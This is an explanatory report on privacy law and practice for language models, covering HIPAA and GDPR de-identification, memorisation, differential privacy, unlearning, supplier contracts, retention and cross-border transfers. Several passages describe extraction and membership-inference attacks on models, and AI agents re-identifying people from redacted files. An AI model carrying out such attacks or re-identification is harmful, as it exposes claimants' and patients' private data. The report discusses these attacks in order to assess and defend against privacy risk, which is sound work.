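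The same file can count as de-identified under HIPAA and as personal data under the GDPR. HIPAA lets a hospital attach a code for re-identifying a patient later, provided that the code is not derived from information about her and the hospital does not disclose how to reverse it. Under the GDPR that file would be pseudonymised, and the hospital would still hold personal data. Removing a fixed list of identifiers can also leave a patient recognisable if her story is unusual. Suppose a note describes a woman in her forties who was knocked off her bicycle by a hearse during a charity ride in 2025. The note contains no name, exact date or town, and a records clerk might well pass it, but anyone who finds the local newspaper's report will know who she is.

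### What redaction software leaves behind

Software can remove names from a payroll table by deleting the name column, but in doctors' notes and claim letters it has to find the identifiers in the prose first. The software's *recall* is the share of the identifiers in the text that it finds.

Even high recall leaves many files exposed. If a note contains 20 identifiers, the software finds each with a probability of 99%, and its misses are independent, then the chance that it finds all of them is 0.99 to the power 20, or about 82%. About 18% of notes keep at least one identifier. For the insurer's 20,000 claims, assuming 20 identifiers in each, the figures are:

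| Recall | Identifiers missed | Files with at least one missed identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20,000 | about 12,800 (64%) |
| 99% | 4,000 | about 3,640 (18%) |
| 99.9% | 400 | about 400 (2%) |

In practice, misses are rarely independent. Software that does not recognise an unusual surname will probably overlook it every time it appears. If all the misses fell in the same files, 99% recall would leave identifiers in only 1% of files, but every identifier in those files would remain. The true share lies between 1% and 20%. The type of identifier missed also matters, since a leftover date reveals much less than a leftover name.

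The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the anonymisation works for every person in it, so if the insurer cannot separate the files where anonymisation failed from the rest, it has to treat all 20,000 as personal data.

The insurer can measure recall on its own files by having people mark every identifier in a sample and comparing their marks with the software's. The sample has to be large. If reviewers check 300 identifiers and find that the software missed none, they can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 identifiers without a miss, or 150 files. The reviewers will make mistakes too. The survey *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) points out that anonymising text is difficult even for human annotators, because it involves more than spotting a fixed set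 of categories.

Replacing names with invented ones instead of black bars may limit the harm from any real names left in the text, because a reader who comes across "Mrs Lindqvist" cannot tell whether she is real. One of the EDPB's examples supports this approach. Someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation, but gets only one right and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not regard this as effective identification.

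### Identifying people without their names

The EDPB proposes three criteria for deciding whether data are anonymous once the obvious identifiers have been removed. *No record isolation* means no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. *No linkage* means nobody can match a record to another dataset about the same person. *No inference* means nobody can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about an individual from the data. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, they need closer analysis, and may still be anonymous if the failure does not let anyone single a person out.

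Summary figures can also reveal information about one person. In the EDPB's example, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that it has six engineers, and that five of them form a team which costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The result is different when a conclusion about someone comes from a general pattern rather than from her own records. If old loan records show that people with certain characteristics often default, a bank may conclude that a new applicant is a high risk. This conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old records personal, because she was never in them. To tell the two situations apart, the EDPB suggests producing the data once with a person's records and once without. If the same conclusion about her follows from both versions, it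 did not come from her records.

Claim files do badly on these criteria because re-identification generally works best on individual records with many precise details, such as a long medical history. Language models also make the work cheaper. If an investigator needed 15 minutes to compare each redacted claim with local news reports, 20,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, which the insurer could plausibly call a disproportionate effort. A team of AI agents could do much of it in parallel without anyone reading the files. The EDPB expects agents to reduce the time and cost further, particularly where the missing information is public, so an insurer that relies on re-identification being a disproportionate effort has to repeat its assessment as prices fall.

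### What a model remembers

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next piece of text, called a token, more accurately. A model trained on thousands of settlement letters mostly learns general patterns, such as how a polite offer begins. But if it correctly predicts which diagnosis follows a particular claimant's name, it has *memorised* that detail, because it couldn't have worked it out from general patterns.

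*Extraction* means getting memorised text out of a model. Someone might type the opening of a letter, including the cyclist's name, and see whether the model continues with her real accident date. *Membership inference* is a weaker attack that only establishes whether her letter was in the training data. If the model was trained solely on injury claims, though, that is enough to reveal that she was involved in one.

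Saha and Sinha describe a measure called memorisation accuracy. A tester feeds the model a training text and counts how often the token the model ranks as most likely to come next is the actual next token. In a passage of 50 tokens the model makes 49 predictions, and if 47 are right, its memorisation accuracy is 96%. A high score alone does not prove memorisation, since any good model can complete common phrases such as "Yours sincerely" without having memorised the text, so testers compare the score with the model's score on other text.

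According to research that Saha and Sinha cite, a model's tendency to memorise and reproduce a passage grows more than proportionally with the number of copies in its training data. A claimant whose dispute produced 30 letters, each repeating the same heading and description of her injury, is therefore at greater risk than one who received a single offer. Removing duplicates before training reduces this risk and costs little.

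In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to a German government consultation, the law professor Pesch (2025) writes that researchers have extracted training data, some of it personal, from all the relevant pre-trained language models. Nobody has found an efficient way to extract this data systematically, so nobody knows how much of it the models hold. But Pesch does not think this should decide whether a company may use such a model. A company that gives a pre-trained model a fixed task usually does not increase the risk to the people in the model's original training data. Once the company fine-tunes the model on its own records, those records become the main concern.

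### Hamburg against the EDPB

Hamburg's data protection authority took the most permissive position. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that language models store no personal data. On this view, an organisation has no duties under the GDPR for keeping a model on its servers, but the GDPR still covers the model's training, prompts and answers.

The paper mainly argues that a model's weights contain no personal data. A model breaks the name Mia Müller into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely one fragment is to follow another. In the authority's view, neither the fragments nor these probabilities relate to a particular person, whereas the IP addresses and vehicle numbers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data point to a specific device or car. The authority also rejects a comparison with encryption,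 because it says no key can restore a model's training data the way a key completely restores an encrypted text.

The authority's second argument is that extracting training data from a model takes considerable effort. It acknowledges that fine-tuned models have sometimes reproduced their training data, but says this typically requires a deliberate attack by experts, who also need the original data to confirm what they have found. One research team put the cost of its attack at only $200, but the authority replies that this covered just the 25 million queries, not the experts' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It adds that bypassing a model's safeguards might be illegal in Germany.

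Five months later, in Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected that general conclusion. Information can relate to a person even if it is stored in a form that only a machine can read, and personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate her voice. Authorities have to assess the rest case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract her data directly from the model and that a query could produce it, even by accident.

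The developer has to supply the evidence. Authorities can look at how it selected and filtered its data, whether its training method limits memorisation, and which attacks it has tested the model against. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that type of attack. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download. A developer that cannot document effective measures may be in breach of the GDPR's accountability principle, even if its model contains no personal data.

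The EDPB's argument about storage is more convincing than Hamburg's. A hard disk also holds a name as fragments that mean nothing individually, and the important question is whether someone can recover the name. Hamburg's point about effort is stronger, but less so for a fine-tuned model, because the insurer has the original claim files and could check an extracted letter against them in seconds. Pesch adds that a prompt as simple as "Who is…" can be enough to make a chatbot produce training data. The Swiss law firm VISCHER, in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), suggested a middle position, in which the answer depends on who writes the prompts and can see the outputs. The Court of Justice later took a similar approach to coded data in the SRB case.

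Hamburg's data protection authority may no longer hold its original view. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority expressly abandoned it at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. The official minutes record that the authority made a statement, but not what it said. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

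In practice, the two positions differ less over fine-tuning than this dispute suggests. The Hamburg DPA also requires a lawful basis for the training, recommends using as little personal data as possible, and wants organisations to add filters to stop that data being extracted. An insurer that follows either authority has to reduce the personal data in its claim letters before training.

### Differential privacy

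Redaction removes the identifiers that somebody thought to look for. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can influence the trained model, whatever the record contains. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

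Adding or removing one record must not make any outcome much more likely. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. This requirement is close to the EDPB's test, which compares the result with and without a person's records.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the cyclist's letter was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52% sure if epsilon is 0.1, and 73% sure if it is 1, ignoring delta. With an epsilon of 8 the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost nothing. Actual attacks may be far less successful than these limits allow, but the insurer would have to show that by testing.

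The definition protects one record, so the insurer has to decide what counts as a record. If each letter is a record and the cyclist received 12, her overall epsilon is up to 12 times the epsilon for a single letter. Counting everything about one claimant as a single record is safer, but it still misses some information, since the cyclist may also appear as a witness in somebody else's file.

To train a model this way, developers usually modify the standard training algorithm. Saha and Sinha explain that developers calculate how each example would change the model's weights, cap the size of that change, and add random noise to the combined changes. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, but it can also hide genuine patterns that only a few examples support. A model trained this way could therefore learn the insurer's usual tone from 20,000 claims but fail to learn how the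 insurer words offers for rare spinal injuries.

Private training takes more computing power, and some studies in the survey report a severe loss of performance. Newer methods reduce the loss by adding noise only where the text is sensitive. But the developer then has to identify the sensitive passages, which is expensive for a large dataset, and any identifier that the detection step misses gets no protection. The insurer can train one model with noise and one without, and compare their drafts to see how much the noise reduces their quality.

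The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures that support a claim of anonymity, but its Opinion 28/2024 does not specify a sufficient value of epsilon.

### Synthetic data

The insurer could also train on invented claims. A few hundred fictional letters that its staff write from scratch would contain no claimant's data and may be enough to teach a model the house style. The Hamburg DPA recommends synthetic data for fine-tuning wherever it is suitable.

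More often, developers train a generator on real files and have it produce thousands of imitations. The generator is a model that can memorise, so an imitation may contain a real claimant's story under a false name. The EDPB applies the inference criterion to synthetic data as it does to AI models, and the data fail if someone can use them to learn something specific and meaningful about a person in the original files. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this risk but again loses detail. The loss is greatest for rare injuries, because a faithful imitation of the only such case in the files would identify the claimant.

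### Erasing and correcting data in a fine-tuned model

Two years after her claim, the cyclist learns that the insurer used her letters to fine-tune a model, and she asks the insurer to erase her data. The insurer may be able to keep the claim file, because the right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation needs for legal claims. That exception does not cover the copy of her letters used for training. The insurer generally has one month to respond, or three for complex requests.

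On Hamburg's 2024 view, her right covers the training files, the prompts and the answers, but not the model. If the model is not anonymous under the EDPB's test, the GDPR applies to the model as well, and the insurer has to find a way to remove her data from it. It has several options:

- **Retrain without her letters.** This is the cleanest solution. The insurer deletes the fine-tuned version, removes her letters from the training files and fine-tunes the original model again. Doing this for every request would be costly, but the insurer could collect the requests and retrain once a month.
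- **Make the model unlearn them.** Ordinary training makes a text more likely. Unlearning runs the same process in reverse on her letters until the model predicts them no better than comparison text. Saha and Sinha report that this is cheaper than retraining and usually does little harm to performance.
- **Filter the output.** A program blocks answers that mention her. The data stay in the weights, so a filter does not protect her from anyone who can obtain the model itself.

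Unlearning some people's data can make the data of those who remain easier to attack, according to research cited by Pesch and by Saha and Sinha. Pesch disputes suppliers' claims that removal is impossible, saying it is only laborious, but accepts that a filter may be adequate in individual cases. A filter until the next monthly retraining seems defensible for a model that only the insurer's claims handlers can query.

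Correction is harder. If the claims database records a fracture of the wrong wrist, a clerk can change one field, but a model has no such field to change. The Hamburg DPA notes that developers cannot adjust specific parameters without risking the model's overall functioning. The insurer can correct the source letter and retrain the model, and must in any case correct any wrong statement the model has already put into her file. Retraining on corrected files will not reliably prevent new errors, because a model can invent a false detail even about someone who never appeared in its training data.

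To do any of this, the insurer has to know whose letters it used. It therefore needs a record of which claim files went into each version of the model, and that record is personal data too.

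## What changes when the model runs on a supplier's servers or in another country?

An insurer that sends claim files to a model on a supplier's servers remains responsible for them under the GDPR. It needs a contract that binds the supplier to its instructions and a legal ground for any transfer of the data outside the European Economic Area. In the EDPB's view, both requirements still apply when names are replaced with codes. Most of the leading suppliers are American, so European customers also have to consider what data American courts and intelligence agencies can demand from those suppliers.

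### The processor contract

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a binding written contract. The contract must describe the purpose and duration of the processing, the types of data and the people concerned. It must also oblige the processor to:

- follow the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad
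- keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality
- use subcontractors only with the controller's authorisation and under the same obligations
- help with people's requests, data breaches and impact assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- provide evidence of compliance and allow audits

Most customers of large AI companies don't negotiate these terms but accept a standard document such as OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which covers every item on the list but limits some of them. Customers can audit OpenAI at most once a year and at their own expense, and where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its existing audit reports instead. A customer has 30 days to object to a new subcontractor. If the two sides find no solution, either can end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees. The customer's settings also count as instructions,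 so an administrator who switches on a feature that stores conversations has instructed OpenAI to store them.

The schedule at the end of the addendum states that "no sensitive data is intended to be transferred" except what users include unexpectedly. An insurer that sends surgeons' reports every day does intend to transfer sensitive data, so it should have the description corrected before it starts. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected to a vague contract in March 2024, when it found that the European Commission's licence for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and why. The Commission had to change the terms, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

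OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names 19 outside companies, six of which supply computing infrastructure. Two others, TaskUs and Accenture, moderate content, partly from the Philippines. When OpenAI's systems flag content as breaking its policies, the company may share samples with these contractors. A social worker's note about a violent parent could reach a reviewer in the Philippines this way, unless the customer has an arrangement that rules out human review.

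### When the supplier becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. The clearest example is a supplier that uses the cyclist's file to train a model it sells to all its customers. The supplier would be pursuing its own purpose, so it would need its own lawful basis and an Article 9 exception. The insurer would also have to justify handing over the file for training, and could not rely on the legal claims exception to do so.

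A customer can cause this by changing one setting. OpenAI lets business customers opt in to sharing their inputs, outputs and fine-tuning data for training, either for the whole organisation or for a single project. The insurer should keep that setting off wherever claims are involved.

Monitoring for misuse is harder to classify. It protects the service the customer bought, which is consistent with the supplier acting as a processor, but the supplier also enforces its own rules and decides what to flag. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety filters to enforce its usage policy, even for customers with zero data retention. Because GDPR roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, a supplier that does this could be a controller for the monitoring even if the contract calls it a processor. The insurer can reduce the uncertainty by including the monitoring in its instructions to the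 supplier, with a purpose and a time limit.

### Business terms compared

None of the four large suppliers trains on business customers' data without permission. They differ more in what data they keep and where they run the model.

| Supplier | What it keeps by default | How to avoid this | Choice of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (programming interface) | Logs for up to 30 days | Zero data retention, on approval and for some features | Storage in ten regions, processing in three |
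| Anthropic | Generally up to 30 days, but at least 30 for its strongest models | Zero data retention, on approval; a temporary option for the strongest models | Depends on the platform |
| Microsoft | Samples selected for misuse review | Approved customers can have storage for human review switched off | Customer's geography, unless it picks the "Global" option |
| Google Cloud (2025 terms) | Some prompts, to check for misuse; 30 days if the model uses Google Search | Exemption from misuse logging on request | Regional or global |

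The terms for a model can differ even on a single platform. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, with Anthropic as the processor for one and Google for the other. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to its strongest models on every platform, so a bank that bought Claude through Amazon to have Amazon as its only processor should ask who holds the retained copy.

OpenAI charges 10% more to keep data in a European region when customers use eligible models released since 5 March 2026. It also requires customers outside the United States to first get approval for one of its restricted retention arrangements. Its commitment to keep data in the region covers the content of prompts and answers but not account details, billing records and usage statistics, some of which are personal data about the insurer's own staff.

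### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI's zero data retention covers ordinary requests but not features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files, searchable document collections, batch jobs and fine-tuning. With this setting on, OpenAI does not keep a one-page brief the insurer sends or the letter the model writes from it. But if the insurer uploads 400 pages of medical reports for the model to search, OpenAI still keeps them until the insurer deletes them.

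OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes another exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. The filter could mistakenly flag legitimate photographs from a children's hospital or a child protection team.

Anthropic offers zero data retention for eligible programming interfaces, for products that run on a business customer's access key, and for its coding assistant Claude Code on enterprise plans. The offer does not cover the ordinary Claude chat application. Approval applies to one account at a time, so a company with several has to mention them all. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, zero retention is also unavailable in any workspace that has access to the strongest models. An administrator who enables Claude Fable 5.2 for the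 software team should therefore keep it out of the workspace that handles claims.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs for detecting misuse have converged since August, when Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' retention policies. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works on content in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. The logs are stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software searches them, and the customer's staff review what it flags. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal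 applications.

This is an improvement for a hospital or a bank, because the supplier's employees can no longer read the files. But a copy still exists, and it now belongs to the customer. The insurer has to secure a log containing claimants' medical details, set a deletion period for it, and search it when the cyclist asks what data the insurer holds about her.

### Consumer accounts

Personal accounts have very different terms. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out, and opting out affects only new conversations, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. In its guidance for consumer services, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". Anthropic's consumer plans also allow training unless the user opts out, with retention of up to five years, according to BAA Atlas'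 *Does Claude train on your data?*, a third-party summary of the 2025 terms.

If a claims handler pastes the surgeon's report into a personal ChatGPT account, no processor contract applies. The handler has disclosed health data to a company that may use it for its own purposes, and the insurer cannot see or delete the conversation. The same is true of paid Plus and Pro accounts, which are also consumer plans.

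### The New York Times order

A supplier's promise to delete data usually has an exception for legal obligations. In May 2025, for example, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for evidence.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. Team was a business plan for smaller organisations, so the order could cover a law firm with a dozen staff but not a bank with an Enterprise contract.

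Some exempt customers were better protected than others. OpenAI had no logs to preserve for customers with zero retention. It did store Enterprise customers' conversations. The court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that its order excluded these conversations, but another court could decide differently.

OpenAI and the publishers then agreed to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from saving new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still has to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers identified, wherever the users are.

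In January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, as National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. The publishers later asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The risk of such sanctions gives suppliers a reason to keep more logs.

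The contract's wording of the exception also matters for European customers. Article 28 lets a processor depart from the controller's instructions only if EU or member state law requires it. OpenAI's addendum refers to any "applicable law to which OpenAI is subject", which could include American law. In 2024 the EDPB accepted that such broader wording does not in itself breach Article 28, but said that it does not release the processor from its GDPR duties.

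### Sending data abroad

Opening data from outside Europe can count as a transfer, even if the file stays on a European server. If an engineer in San Francisco opens a prompt stored in Frankfurt, that is a transfer to the United States, and the GDPR requires a legal ground for it.

The simplest legal ground for sending personal data abroad is an adequacy decision. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as the EU's formal finding that a country, territory, sector or international organisation protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. Data can then go there without extra safeguards. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have adequacy decisions. The US decision covers only companies that have certified that they follow the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

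For other recipients, organisations mostly use standard contractual clauses, which the European Commission has approved and which the sender and recipient sign unchanged. The current version dates from June 2021 and has different modules for different roles, such as a controller sending data to a processor. A customer in the European Economic Area signs with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which then sends data on to other companies under these clauses or an adequacy decision.

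The clauses bind the companies that sign them but not foreign governments. The Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment therefore also required senders to assess the law of the destination country. The insurer, or its supplier, has to list who receives the claim files and in which countries, and find out whether the authorities there can obtain the files more easily than EU law allows. If so, it has to add safeguards or stop the transfer.

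Encryption, the usual safeguard, works poorly for language models because they have to process readable text. It does protect a stored backup if the keys stay in Europe. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB could not identify an effective technical measure for cloud services that need unencrypted data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. Hardware that shields data during computation may now weaken that conclusion.

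### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework in December 2026

The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is still valid, so a European company can rely on it to send personal data to a certified American supplier. The Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). Both cases began with complaints by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems.

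On 3 September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed the first challenge to the present framework, brought by the French member of parliament Philippe Latombe. He appealed on 31 October, asking the Court of Justice to annul the adequacy decision itself (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The Court has yet to rule.

It might never reach that question. Latombe sued directly, so he had to show that the decision affected him personally, as EU Law Analysis (2025) explains. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* notes that the General Court rejected his arguments without deciding whether he was entitled to bring the case. Schrems did not have to show this in his earlier challenges because an Irish court referred them.

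In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2026 against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission. This is a newer threat to the framework because the agency enforces companies' promises under it. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by noyb, the organisation that Schrems founded, argues that the ruling has major implications for transfers. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reports that Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July. But *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes representatives of the US Department of Commerce and the European Commission who said in November that the ruling does not threaten the framework's core functions. These officials work for the governments that negotiated the framework, and the Commission also defended the two earlier frameworks until the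 EU Court of Justice struck them down.

If the Court struck down the framework, the obvious fallback would be standard contractual clauses, which many suppliers' contracts already include. How much they would help depends on the Court's reasons. The clauses do not rely on the Federal Trade Commission, so a judgment about its independence would leave them largely intact. But if the Court found that US surveillance goes too far, that would also undermine the transfer assessments the clauses depend on, because the same surveillance laws apply to data sent under the clauses as under the framework.

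### Storage in Europe and the CLOUD Act

Even if the insurer chooses OpenAI's European region, and the data are stored and the model runs only there, an American authority may be able to obtain the data. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever they are stored. Congress passed the law after Microsoft refused to comply with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin.

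A US court's reach therefore depends on who controls the data. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary belongs to an American parent, and a US court would ask whether the parent can obtain the files. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, and any transfer also needs a ground under the GDPR. A supplier that receives an American warrant for the cyclist's file may therefore have to break either US law or the GDPR. The insurer might not find out, because OpenAI promises to tell customers about such demands only as far as the law permits.

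Customers can reduce this risk for stored data by holding their own encryption keys, depending on where the keys are kept. OpenAI supports key services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers who use any other service have to synchronise their keys with one of those three. Anthropic's new safeguards likewise store logs in the customer's account with one of these companies, so "infrastructure the customer controls" can still be an account rented from an American company.

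### The argument over European hosting

Supporters of European-controlled hosting want a supplier with no American parent company that a US court could give orders to. They can cite Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, who told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

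They also worry about losing the service. The press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The Hague Insider's *Could a US Supreme Court ruling bring down the EU-US Data Privacy* (2026) discusses what would happen to the thousands of European organisations that use American cloud providers if the framework collapsed. An insurer whose model is hosted by a European company would not have to rebuild its claims system in a hurry in that case.

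Others think the risk is overstated. Even with the CLOUD Act, American officials generally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime, to obtain the content of files on European servers. The US Department of Justice also advises prosecutors to approach a company directly before turning to its cloud provider. Carniaux also testified that the situation he had been asked about had never occurred. European authorities have similar powers. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, they can order providers that offer services in the EU to produce data wherever it is stored.

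A host with its head office in Europe can still fall under American jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. An organisation avoids the supplier altogether only if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, which it then has to secure itself. A customer who leaves an American supplier may have to accept a weaker model or a host with fewer security staff.

The choice of supplier depends on whose data are in the files. American prosecutors are unlikely to want the cyclist's wrist X-rays, and she is in more danger from a criminal who breaks into a badly secured server. For her insurer, an American supplier with European processing, zero retention and a documented transfer assessment is a defensible choice while the framework stands. A law firm that defends people under US sanctions has good reason to pay for a supplier outside the jurisdiction of American courts,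 because an American investigator might seek its files.

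## What do health privacy rules add?

Health privacy rules add conditions on who may handle a patient's record and under what contract. Some European countries also restrict where the servers may be located. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital put a medical record into a language model without asking the patient, as long as the supplier has signed the contract HIPAA requires. But HIPAA does not protect a copy that the patient herself pastes into a consumer chatbot.

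### Who HIPAA covers

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers that bill electronically, to health plans, and to clearinghouses, which convert claims data between formats. The law calls all three *covered entities*. According to Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024), health plans include the group plans that employers run for their staff. HIPAA also applies to *business associates*, the service providers that handle protected health information for a covered entity.

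HIPAA does not cover personnel files, even when the employer is a hospital, as the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) notes in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025).

If the injured cyclist had been hit in Ohio, HIPAA would bind the hospital that set her wrist but not the driver's insurer, because car insurers are not covered entities. The hospital would normally need her signed authorisation to send the insurer her records. Once the insurer had the records, HIPAA would not limit what it could give its model, although state insurance law might.

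### The business associate agreement

A company that runs a language model on patient records for a hospital is a business associate, and the two must sign a business associate agreement before the hospital shares any records. The agreement must list the permitted uses, and its terms on security, breaches, subcontractors and deletion resemble those of a GDPR processor contract. Suppliers sign these agreements only for selected business services, so a doctor who uses a personal chatbot account for patient notes has no agreement.

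| What the supplier wants to do | Does HIPAA allow it? |
|---|---|
| Draft a discharge letter for the hospital | Yes, if the agreement covers it |
| Run the model on another company's cloud | Yes, if that company signs a matching agreement |
| Remove identifiers and keep the result for its own research | Only if the agreement permits de-identification |
| Train a model for all its customers on identifiable records | Generally only with each patient's authorisation |
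| Sell the records | Only with each patient's authorisation |

Suppliers and hospitals can disagree about whether a supplier may train its models on patient records. An agreement may let a supplier, as a business associate, use records for its own "proper management and administration", and the supplier could argue that this includes improving its product. The phrase fits bookkeeping and legal compliance much better than it fits building a model to sell to other hospitals. A hospital can avoid the dispute by banning such training in the agreement. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) suggests considering such a restriction, along with audit rights over how the supplier uses the data.

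### What the model may read

Covered entities may use protected health information without the patient's authorisation for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, which include quality reviews and staff training. Most hospital uses of a language model fit one of these purposes. Summarising a chart before surgery counts as treatment, drafting an appeal against a health plan's refusal to pay counts as payment, and checking old charts for missed infections counts as operations.

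HIPAA then limits how much patient information the hospital may use. The Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025) describes a duty to limit many uses, disclosures and requests to the minimum information necessary. The appeal about a knee operation should therefore not include the patient's psychiatric notes.

The rule has an exception for treatment. When a surgeon asks a family doctor for a patient's records in order to treat the patient, neither doctor has to work out which pages are the minimum needed. The GDPR's data minimisation principle has no equivalent exception.

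The exception for treatment covers only disclosures to healthcare providers and requests by them, though people often assume it covers any use of records for treatment. It doesn't cover disclosures to a software company, which is not a healthcare provider, or the hospital's own internal uses, which are not disclosures. For internal uses, the hospital must decide which staff need which records. It can give a surgeon the whole chart if the job requires it, and it is sensible to let the surgeon's assistant read what the surgeon may read. The agreement with the supplier must stay within the same limits.

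HHS may loosen the rule further. It has published a revision of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had expected to include a new exception for disclosures involving health plans when they coordinate a patient's care. A health plan that wants to feed whole charts to a care-coordination model should check the final wording first.

### The Security Rule's risk analysis

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic health information and has no separate chapter on AI. Morgan Lewis reports that Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, told a conference in April 2026 that the rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology.

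The rule requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of patient data. For a model that summarises charts, the hospital would take much the same steps as in a GDPR impact assessment, including tracing every stored copy and choosing measures against each risk. The analysis should cover faulty summaries as well as stolen passwords, because integrity means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, for example, a clerk could rely on it and overwrite a correct entry.

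Stannard named three AI risks: leaks, poisoned data (tampered with to mislead the model), and patient data reaching a supplier that has not signed an agreement. The enforcement office already pursues organisations that skip the risk analysis. It intends to also pursue those that write the analysis but have no detailed plan for managing the risks.

### A revision that is not in force

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025 but has not adopted it, and states that the existing rule remains in effect during the rulemaking. The official record shows 4,747 comments and no effective date. Many vendors' web pages nevertheless present the proposed rule as current law.

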